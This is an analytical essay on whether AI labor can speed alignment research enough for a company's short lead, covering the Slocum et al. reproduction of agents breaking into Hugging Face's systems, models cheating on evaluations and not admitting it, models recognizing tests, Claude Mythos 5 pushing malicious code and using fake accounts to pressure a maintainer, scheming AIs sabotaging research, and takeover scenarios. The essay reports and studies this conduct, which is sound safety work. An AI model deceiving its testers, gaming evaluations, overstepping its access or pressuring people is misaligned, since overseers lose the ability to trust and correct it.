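Agents can fix a failure only after somebody finds it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) asked in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* whether testing could have revealed the danger beforehand. They divided the incident into four kinds of misbehavior, such as agents asking one another for help through a shared system that wasn't meant for messages. They then tried to get publicly available models to repeat these behaviors.

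Doing this by hand took a lot of work, so they automated it. One AI agent invented a situation, another acted in it, and a third model judged whether the behavior had appeared. All four behaviors turned up, but requests for help were so rare that finding them accounted for most of the cost. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts that gives an 80% chance of at least one success is

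N = ln(0.2) / ln(1 − p).

Finding a behavior that appears in 1% of attempts takes about 160 attempts, and finding one that appears in 0.1% takes about 1,600. Because no attempt depends on another, a developer with ten times as many chips can finish in about a tenth of the time.

Slocum and colleagues then ran the attempts in waves and added an agent that read each wave's results and suggested what to try in the next. This cut the compute needed for an 80% chance of success by a factor of 2.2. They tried it on only one behavior, with the same model as tester and target. Each wave can also start only after the previous one finishes, so the time needed may fall by less than the compute.

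The agents were looking for behaviors that people had already described. Slocum and colleagues could list these behaviors because the incident had already happened, and they note that standard alignment tests don't cover most of them. More compute would have made the search faster or more thorough, but the researchers would still have needed to know what to search for.

### Where checking is cheap, and where it isn't

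AI labor produces the most progress when checking the work takes almost no effort, as can be the case in mathematics. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, however long the proof is, so people need to confirm only that the theorem is the one they meant. Alignment researchers have no comparable check, because nobody knows how to write "this system will do what its developers intend" as a statement that a computer could prove.

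AI does much worse when people have to judge the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test, run by a Princeton-led team, that is closer to alignment research. The team gave an agent six days to work on the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers, then had the original authors review what it wrote. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both.

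The agents had some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When an AI reviewer criticized a draft, they added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one stopped seven hours early, so they didn't turn the resources they had left into better work. Two papers are a tiny sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

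Better models seem to help more than longer runs. Inc. Russia reports that Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because the system described work it hadn't done. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 papers that passed, while six systems wrote none that did. Astra's median time was 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and did poorly. Astra also judged the papers, so its lead may be exaggerated. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

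### Convincing but wrong

Bad research does little harm if people can recognize it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often won't recognize bad alignment research. The team works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. They conclude that an AI doing alignment research could produce a compelling but catastrophically wrong safety case even if it isn't scheming and people review its work.

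Alignment progress is hard to measure because nobody can safely find out whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes that look for warning signs inside a model. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train AI on people's ratings of such work, its remaining mistakes will be the ones people tend to miss.

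Adding up the evidence is hard too, even if every paper is correct. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.0017%. But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and the results aren't evidence either way in that case, the chance of scheming is about 5%, or about 3,000 times higher. Another thousand papers with the same assumption would still leave it at about 5%.

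Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Copies of one model share its blind spots. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They can write more papers than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Experiments and the theory of relativity, for example, led physicists to abandon the widespread nineteenth-century belief that light traveled through an invisible ether. But in alignment, a developer might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

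Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, and when AISI asked them about it, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone, but warns that cheating is especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety research, where success is hard to verify. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends more on how developers train models than on how capable the models are.

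Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly, the agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its failure. But the agents and the monitor that checked them both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that this model can detect in its own work.

Nobody has shown that AI research contains more undetected errors than human research. Such errors are hard to count, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect them but don't estimate how common they are. They accept that many of today's mistakes are fairly easy to catch. Wen and colleagues noticed their agents' tricks, and testing on new datasets showed that one method didn't generalize. Human alignment research also relies on proxies and shared assumptions. A developer with a short lead has to weigh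 the errors in AI research against the small amount of work humans could finish in the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that would help supply the missing rate. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen. The larger problem is how to train AI to make good judgments when people can't reliably grade those judgments. Developers could train it on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or break a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think both approaches are promising but unproven. Some of the parts would still need difficult judgment, and current methods for combining the parts don't handle their shared assumptions well.

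### Carlsmith's reasons for hope

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, shares many of these worries but thinks there is a real chance of success. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. In what he calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. People have a good record of doing this in physics and biology, and Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is similar. They have a much weaker record in conceptual research, where they can only think and argue because no experiment or proof can settle the question. This includes philosophy and some alignment work, such as identifying new threats and planning an overall strategy.

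He hopes that AI can first automate the empirical work, and that this work can then make conceptual work easier to evaluate. Alignment researchers can examine and rerun a model as often as they like, at computer speed, which a biologist can't do with an animal. Companies that want AI to do other sciences also have a commercial reason to learn how to evaluate its research. By running a great many automated experiments, developers could find out which ways of supervising AI work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether readers can find them with AI help.

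Carlsmith wants this to produce AI that does alignment research safely and as well as the best people. That is a much less demanding goal than aligning superintelligence, and he is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't require a major conceptual advance. He compares it to building an AI physicist, which wouldn't necessarily require its builders to do much new physics.

The results from 2026 support only part of this. Agents are already very good at improving a measured score, but they failed in the Princeton-led experiment, which was closer to normal science. Carlsmith's plan requires them to be good at both kinds of work. The Carnegie Mellon experiment included models newer than Claude Opus 4.8, but none of the 135 papers met every condition set by the original researchers.

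Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. agree that a safety case requires judgment that no experiment can replace. They differ mainly on how far people can be trusted to supply that judgment for the first AIs that do research. Carlsmith thinks the amount needed may be small enough for people to manage. Bowkis et al. think people could misjudge even these AIs, and a misaligned one could then help assess its own successor. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming AI could distort the experiments or hold back its best research, in which case much of his optimism no longer applies.

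### Models that suspect a test

Most of these experiments also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. When Slocum and colleagues recreated the Hugging Face incident, the models often wrote that they might be in a test or an artificial task, most often a check on whether they would make up data.

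A model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. But suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of them, and the developer will underestimate the problem by a factor of 10. Running a hundred times as many tests would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

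This has already made it hard to tell whether alignment is improving. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted (AISI, 2026). Newer models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realized they were in a test. If the models realized they were in a test, the alignment work of those months may have achieved very little.

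A good test result is less reassuring than it looks, but bad behavior in a test is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked when it would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

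In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognize a test. This rule stops agents from raising the score by making the model more suspicious that it is being tested, but it doesn't reduce any suspicion the model already had.

### Which kinds of work compute can buy

Compute and AI labor now seem to convert freely into progress at training well-measured failures out of models, at least for teams of five to twelve agents. We don't know whether a thousand agents would achieve proportionately more. Compute and labor seem to convert even more freely into progress at searching for a behavior that someone has already described, because the attempts can run in parallel.

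Compute and AI labor can only do so much to speed up deciding what to measure, because people still do most of that work. The faster agents work through the existing benchmarks, the sooner they will have to wait for new ones. Compute and AI labor can also do only so much for safety cases, because reviewers have limited time and more papers can't remove a doubt about an assumption that all the papers share.

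Open-ended research is currently closest to the model-bound case, because today's agents aren't good enough at it. Extra money and time helped them little, while better models seem to help more. Test awareness is model-bound in the more usual sense, because researchers can't learn how a very perceptive model behaves by studying one that notices less.

Failures that emerge only over long periods of real use are time-bound, however many copies of a model a developer watches at once.

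## What must a safety-minded lead be able to buy?

Supporters of using a lead for safety work assume that someone will build dangerous AI regardless, and they would prefer it to be a careful company that is a few months ahead. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four ways to reduce the risk, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. But many people who worry about AI catastrophe think such companies do more harm than good.

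How much the lead has to buy depends on how long people must oversee the research. If they must oversee it to the end, the lead has to cover all of it. In the most detailed version of the strategy, the lead only has to cover enough work to justify handing the research over to trustworthy AIs, which then do the rest much faster than people could.

### Five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, ranks five plans by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Less political will leaves less time for safety work. The last column shows the average speed-up needed to fit the 360 months of alignment work from the earlier example into that time.

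| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through a strong agreement | about 10 years | 3 |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 30 |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 40 to 180 |
| D | A small team inside the company | almost none | out of reach |
| E | Almost nobody | none | out of reach |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. In 2026 he raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. The essay describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. These figures are one person's guesses, so the order of the plans means more than the exact percentages.

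A safety-minded lead is Greenblatt's Plan C. He thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on what AI companies' leaders and staff do.

### When to stop

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is mainly about Plan A. But Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote its supplement, the alignment roadmap, for a company in Plan C. They call it a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is ahead and that its rivals will overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stops. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months. But the leaders lean toward going ahead, and will accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning.

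The first stage, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI triples the effective labor in AI research. From then on, AI is very useful for safety work but also capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern. The company keeps scaling through this second stage and directs more and more AI labor to safety.

The company stops when its AIs reach the lowest level of general ability at which a handoff could work. AIs at this level could do all of the company's AI research and continuing safety work if they were also aligned and had some help with particular weaknesses. They may well not be aligned at that point, and the purpose of the pause is to align them. Larsen's 80% range for how much such AIs would speed up AI research is 5 to 100 times, so the plan's stopping point is hard to locate in advance.

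Greenblatt and Larsen prefer this point to an earlier one because stronger AIs do more safety work in a month and researchers may learn more by studying them. Their argument depends on the risk being fairly low until then. In Gan's model, every month of running a powerful system adds danger, so it is better to stop at the very start.

Continuing to a still more capable model may help little, because Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by then. If people have to follow the research before they can trust it, smarter AIs would spend more time waiting for them. Smarter AIs are also better at hiding their aims. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny add that AIs no smarter than top human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people.

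The company should stop sooner if it can't keep its AIs under control up to the handoff level, or if its lead is long enough to allow an earlier pause as well. It should also consider slowing down early if its security is bad. If China advances mostly through leaked American models and methods, slowing American progress also slows China's, so the company would lose almost none of its lead. The company might continue past the handoff level if it had a method it trusted to prevent scheming, or if the research were model-bound.

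### What the company does with the time

Most of the work is meant to make alignment resemble ordinary machine learning. The company writes tests as close as possible to the tasks the AIs will do after the handoff. It trains the AIs on some of the tests and holds others out to check whether the improvement carries over. This step can be fast once the tests exist, as the experiments on ten alignment failures showed. Greenblatt and Larsen expect building the tests to be a large part of the difficulty, possibly most of it.

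A scheming AI would try to pass the tests, so the company has to deal with scheming separately. It can study AIs that scheme or do something similar, and hope that what works on them also works on a schemer it hasn't caught. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with low confidence, that half the value of this work would come from studying AIs that developed scheming on their own, and a sixth from AIs that researchers train to imitate schemers. The remaining third would come from looser comparisons, such as a model that expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative.

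The AIs also have to become good at research that people can't easily check. The company could train them on problems where the AI can't check its answer as it works, but people can check it afterward. For example, it could ask them to rediscover unpublished ideas, give strategic advice using only what people knew in 2005, or design a rocket without any test flights, which the company would then launch. Such training makes the AIs more capable in general, which could speed up the race, but the hope is that it lets the company stop at a weaker model.

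Some of the AI labor goes toward gaining more time. AIs could design ways to verify compliance with an international agreement without revealing trade secrets, or prepare demonstrations that persuade governments to act. Greenblatt and Larsen also list weapons research that would lengthen a country's lead, which they admit is dangerous.

### When to hand off

The company shouldn't use up its whole lead before the handoff, because its AIs will still have to build more capable successors, keep them aligned, and deal with rivals. Greenblatt and Stastny measure this extra safety work in months of lead. If it takes three months and the company has one month left, the AIs must gain another two, for example by negotiating with rivals or persuading governments to slow the rivals down.

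In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt and Stastny guess that after a good handoff, AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. For the handoff to be good, the AIs must not be scheming, and they must be wise enough to make each new generation more trustworthy than the last. Greenblatt and Stastny call the range of starting points from which this happens a "basin of good deference." They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

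Suppose a company has a six-month lead. For the first five months, people check the research, which limits it to 10 times the pace of today's researchers, so the company gets 50 months of alignment work. It then hands the research off to AIs that work at 300 times today's pace, and the last month yields another 300 months of work. Most of the 350 months of work is done after people have stopped checking it. But the handoff has to be justified by the work done before it, so the plan fails if that takes much more than 50 months of work, however fast the AIs go afterward.

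The roadmap includes four ways the race could then end. The company's AIs could find an alignment method cheap enough for every rival to use, or stay ahead of all of them indefinitely. They could also help governments stop the other projects through regulation, or sabotage those projects. The last option includes the leading company taking over the world. People who support a careful leader because they trust it with a few extra months may not trust it with that much power.

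Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan, because a few months are too short to gain much assurance. This sounds more pessimistic than the 2025 ranking, which puts Plan C between a plan with a 7% risk and one with a 45% risk. They also expect real companies to act much less reasonably than the plan proposes, probably scaling past the safest stopping point while insisting that people are still in charge, and eventually handing over control without ever deciding to.

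### The argument for an early handoff

In September 2026, a reader of Greenblatt's work turned its reasoning into a diagram and added rough numbers. In the diagram, a careful company has a rival that is perhaps three months from a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing new chips. To deal with this safely, the company needs breakthroughs that would take people 25 to 125 years. That is 100 to 500 times as much work as fits into three months at today's pace.

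AIs with human-level judgment might supply the speed-up in several ways:

- They think 50 times as fast as people.
- There are 100,000 of them instead of 1,000 people, which gives a further factor of 10 to 20, since the work doesn't divide perfectly.
- They work around the clock, for a factor of 3.

The product is 1,500 to 3,000, before any gain from better coordination. By Amdahl's law, however, even a small share of slow steps greatly reduces the overall gain. If AIs speed up the rest of the work 1,500 times, the share done at human speed can be at most just under 1% for a 100-fold overall gain, and about one part in 750 for a 500-fold gain.

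Human checking would take far more than that. To be reasonably sure that scheming AIs couldn't cause a catastrophe, people would have to read the research, learn the new techniques and develop intuitions about them, which is roughly as hard as doing the research. The diagram's author guesses that methods such as debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, could raise the speedup to 10 times but not 100. At 10 times, three months would yield two and a half years of progress, when the company needed at least 25 years' worth.

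So the company has to stop checking most of the work, and the outcome then depends on whether the AIs are scheming. According to the argument, it should therefore hand off to the weakest AIs that can do the job, because they are worse at deceiving their testers and the company reaches them with more of its lead left. Companies may be inclined to do the opposite, because a stronger model under close supervision feels safer than a weaker one without it.

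The diagram's author acknowledges that the figure of 100 to 500 doesn't come from any calculation. If the company needed only 10 times as much work as fits into its lead, people might be able to check it all, and the case for an early handoff would be much weaker. I think this estimate is the crux, because a company that overestimates the workload hands control to AIs it could have kept checking, while one that underestimates it runs out of time.

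The argument could fail in other ways. Larger models might scheme less, for example because they need fewer training tasks, so people can grade each one more carefully. Handing off to a scheming AI early is also worse than doing so later, since in the meantime the rival might stumble or governments might step in. And human-level judgment is a demanding requirement, which the agents in the Princeton-led experiment were nowhere near meeting.

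### The trap of one more model

Training and testing a stronger model takes time, even though a company will be tempted to do it because it is running out of time. Suppose the company has six months and needs 300 months of work. AIs with a speed-up of 50 can finish if they start immediately. If the company spends two months testing them first, it has four months left and needs a speed-up of 75. If it then spends another two and a half months training and testing a stronger model, it has a month and a half left and needs a speed-up of 200.

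Each delay makes the current AIs look less adequate and the next model look more necessary. But the next model is harder to trust, so it needs more testing. A company can escape this cycle by making its current AIs better at the work that is causing the delays. This is the main reason to improve their judgment on hard-to-check questions. Companies will probably neglect this skill, because customers can't easily tell which AI gives better advice about problems that take years to unfold.

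Improving judgment could backfire, however. One critic of the diagram imagines an AI whose aims conflict with people's, but which hasn't yet thought clearly enough to notice. Making such an AI better at philosophy and strategy might turn it into a schemer.

### How a lead shrinks

A company may be 12 months ahead in the sense that its rival would need a year to catch up at the ordinary pace of progress. If AI makes the rival's research four times as fast, the lead lasts only three months. In general, if G is the gap in months of ordinary progress, a is how many times faster than usual the rival is moving, and s is the speed-up in alignment research, then

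alignment work bought = G × s / a.

Here is what a 12-month gap buys, in months of work at today's pace:

| Rival's pace (a) | Length of lead | s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 12 months | 12 | 60 | 600 |
| 4 times | 3 months | 3 | 15 | 150 |
| 15 times | 24 days | 0.8 | 4 | 40 |

The speed-up therefore has to be high compared with how fast the rival is catching up, and the same kind of AI raises both.

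Greenblatt expects safety research to go about 3 times as fast on average during the period when AI speeds up the labor in AI research between 3 and 15 times. In one estimate, he raises the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up in safety research, which turns 3 into 1.9 and 15 into 5.1. If the rival's progress really were 15 times as fast, it would close a 12-month gap in 0.8 months. In that time, the company could do about four months' worth of alignment work, a third of what the gap would allow if AI had sped up neither. Gan's model suggests that moving all of the company's compute into safety research could multiply those four months by about 2.7, to 11 months.

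That calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. The rival has weaker AIs than the leader, at least at first. Both chips and labor limit its progress, so 15 times as much labor won't make it 15 times as fast.

Alignment research seems to need labor more than compute, and people can do some of it with no experiments at all, so a sudden abundance of AI labor could help alignment more than capabilities. But some safety research needs a great deal of compute. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who look for recognizable concepts inside a model, once wrote that finding them all would take much more compute than training the model had. Greenblatt estimates that AI labor would help safety less than capabilities, because safety research is more confused and harder to check.

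### How long are leads today?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the lag in hacking ability is six to seven months.

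Other measurements give different answers. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 8 to 10 months when the questions are private, but only 4 to 6 when they are public. The private result may be more informative, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the gap between the top American and Chinese models as 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. That percentage can't be converted directly into the number of months a company could stop for, because even a small difference could take a long time to close if scores are rising slowly.

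Even a gap in months depends on how people measure it. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an older frontier model. The gap then differs depending on whether the lagging model is compared with the next frontier model up or the next one down. The blogger prefers to compare smooth trends fitted to the scores. Epoch AI's figures for open models show how much the choice of method can matter. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have raised the frontier by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months, not four.

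These figures are also retrospective, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A company planning a pause needs to know how soon the follower will reach the leader's present level, and the two times are equal only if progress stays steady. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so a rival improving at that pace would need 28 months to close a 14-point gap, compared with 12 months at the pace of reasoning models.

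The leading company's nearest rival is usually another American company, and its lead over that rival can be much smaller than its lead over China. On one tracker based on the same index, OpenAI went from 5.7 months behind the frontier trend in September 2024 to 1.6 months ahead of it in December. One release can change which company leads. A company that keeps its best model to itself may be further ahead than the index shows, but it can't be sure its rivals aren't doing the same.

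A lead in general capability may not provide much protection. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Where attacking is easier than defending, a careful leader might need to be very far ahead.

### Does staying ahead speed up the race?

A company must keep competing to have a lead at the end. Building better models shows rivals what is possible, attracts investment to the field and gives everyone a reason to hurry. The company may gain a few extra months at the end, but it will have brought the danger closer for everyone.

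Its defenders reply that stepping aside would only let someone worse take the lead. Even a writer who wants AI development to slow down accepts this for individual companies, saying that if Google DeepMind slowed down and Meta overtook it, Meta would probably have a worse alignment plan. But the writer notes that the argument doesn't apply if every company slows down, since no reckless company would take the lead.

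Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how much faster alignment work goes during the lead. Suppose the company's efforts bring dangerous AI forward by a year and give the company a three-month lead. The world loses 12 months of alignment work at today's pace. If the work goes 15 times faster during the lead, the company does 45 months' worth, far more than the world lost. If it goes only three times faster, the company does nine months' worth, and the world would have been better off with the extra year.

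Even the favorable case includes only alignment work. Governments also lose a year of preparation, and AI can't easily help people reach agreement faster. If Soares is right that some insights need many years of uninterrupted thought, a few busy months at the end can't replace the early year. And if the company doesn't stop when the time comes, the world will have lost that year without benefiting from the lead.

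Greenblatt and Larsen also consider letting rivals overtake the company, which they call "self immolation." The company would stop scaling, put all its resources into safety, and offer its results to whoever eventually makes the handoff. It would also send governments and rivals a signal that is hard to dismiss, because few companies would give up first place unless they were really worried.

The safety researchers would then have until the new leader reached a dangerous level, which might be longer than the original lead. But they would be working with an aging model, and the new leader might use their methods poorly or ignore them. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this last argument is self-serving when a company uses it to justify staying in front. They think chief executives would almost certainly reject the idea, though people might later see it as obviously right.

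### What would count against the strategy

The lead strategy needs alignment research to keep up reasonably well with capability research as AI improves. A developer could test this by giving the same agents matched projects of both kinds and recording how much calendar time they save after subtracting the time people spend checking their work. If AI made capability research 15 times as fast for everyone and alignment research only 3 times as fast, rivals could close in less than a month a lead that would once have taken them a year to close. In that time, the leader could do less than two and a half months' worth of alignment work at the old pace. If alignment research fell further behind with each new model, a developer that waited for a better model before pausing would get even less alignment work done during its lead.

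The strategy also needs a leader that will use its lead for safety work. Anthropic gave roughly 6% of its research compute to safety in one week of July 2026, but this doesn't show that the company would refuse to move more in an emergency, or that its safety researchers could use more today. It would be a much worse sign if a company that was several months ahead used its chips to train its next model while its safety teams had useful experiments waiting for compute. The Superalignment team's experience at OpenAI was close to this, although nobody has shown that OpenAI had a lead of several months.

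The lead has to be long enough for both the pause and the period after the handoff. If the closest rival is regularly only a month or two behind, a company that reserves a month for the period after the handoff has almost no time left to pause. Theft of the model could erase the lead overnight, even if the company is far ahead on benchmarks, which is why Greenblatt and Larsen prioritize protecting the model.

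The AIs must also be good enough at open-ended research when the company pauses. If they can write a frontier model's code but still abandon difficult projects after a day, the company will have to fix their judgment quickly or train another model and have less time to use it.

Finally, the company must be able to find out whether its AIs are scheming, and do something about it. Suppose it keeps catching them trying to sabotage research, and training removes only the behavior it caught. Greenblatt and Larsen say the company should tell the public and use the evidence to argue for an international slowdown. They also think it might have to keep using AIs that are probably scheming, because governments may not respond in time. By then, the company would no longer be using its lead to reach a justified handoff.

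## What do responsible scaling commitments assume about how fast safeguards can be made?

A company that plans to use its lead for safety work still has to decide when to stop, and it can do this in advance by making a responsible scaling commitment. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model with that capability would need. It then tests each new model for the capability. If a model has it before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops training or deployment until they are.

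The commitment puts no limit on how long the stop lasts. A company that makes one presumably expects its engineers to finish any missing safeguard quickly. But if the safeguard turns out to need decades of research, the company has promised to stop for decades, and no other company is bound to do the same.

### How long would the stop last?

The developer gets some warning if its tests pick up a capability before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a safeguard needs M months of work at today's human pace, the developer can do the work s times as fast, and the tests give B months of warning. Then

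length of stop = M/s − B,

with no stop at all if the result is zero or less.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the tests and the danger. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer gives about ten months of warning. If AI doubles the pace of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the warning shrinks to about five months.

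| Work needed (M) | Speed-up (s) | Stop with 10 months of warning | Stop with 5 months of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 3 | none | none |
| 360 months | 3 | 110 months | 115 months |
| 360 months | 30 | 2 months | 7 months |

If AI triples the engineers' pace, the company wouldn't have to stop for a year of ordinary engineering. At the same speed-up, it would have to stop for more than nine years to do the thirty years of alignment work from the earlier example. Even with a 30-fold speed-up, the stop could use up a typical lead.

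The warning time is also partly guesswork. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that its tests in one domain hadn't established the buffer, and acknowledged that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling would change the test results.

### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic's original commitment, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Calling the pause temporary assumes that the company would catch up.

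Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It spelled out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what more capable models would need. So nobody could estimate M for the safeguards that mattered most. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had hoped the policy would push its own teams to build safeguards faster and encourage other companies to follow. It already suspected that some later safeguards would be too hard for one company, and hoped governments would see the danger by then and help.

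The pledge also had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, was much looser, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

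### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer committed the company to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone."

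Anthropic's announcement gave other reasons. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected, which made it hard to convince outsiders that a model was dangerous. US politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels at all. For example, the research organization RAND says that SL5, a security standard meant to stop top-priority attacks by the world's most capable hacking institutions, is "currently not possible", and that developers will probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but thought that would undermine the point of having them.

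Much of this depends on how long the stop lasts. A company that stops for three weeks to finish a safeguard doesn't lose its place in the field, so it has little reason to fear that reckless rivals will take over. The problem becomes serious when the stop outlasts the company's lead. When Anthropic gave up the pledge, it in effect gave up the assumption that it could always finish its safeguards in time.

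According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that if crossing a threshold triggers a very costly pause, a company has an incentive not to admit that its model has crossed it. That incentive grows with the expected length of the pause, so it is strongest when the missing safeguard is hardest to build.

### Delay under version 3.4

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, keeps the split that version 3.0 introduced between what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such AI make a strong argument that even top-tier states can't steal the model and that no insider, including the chief executive, can use it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to argue that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe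 on its own.

Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and get better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The company could do all of this and still never be able to make the argument it recommends.

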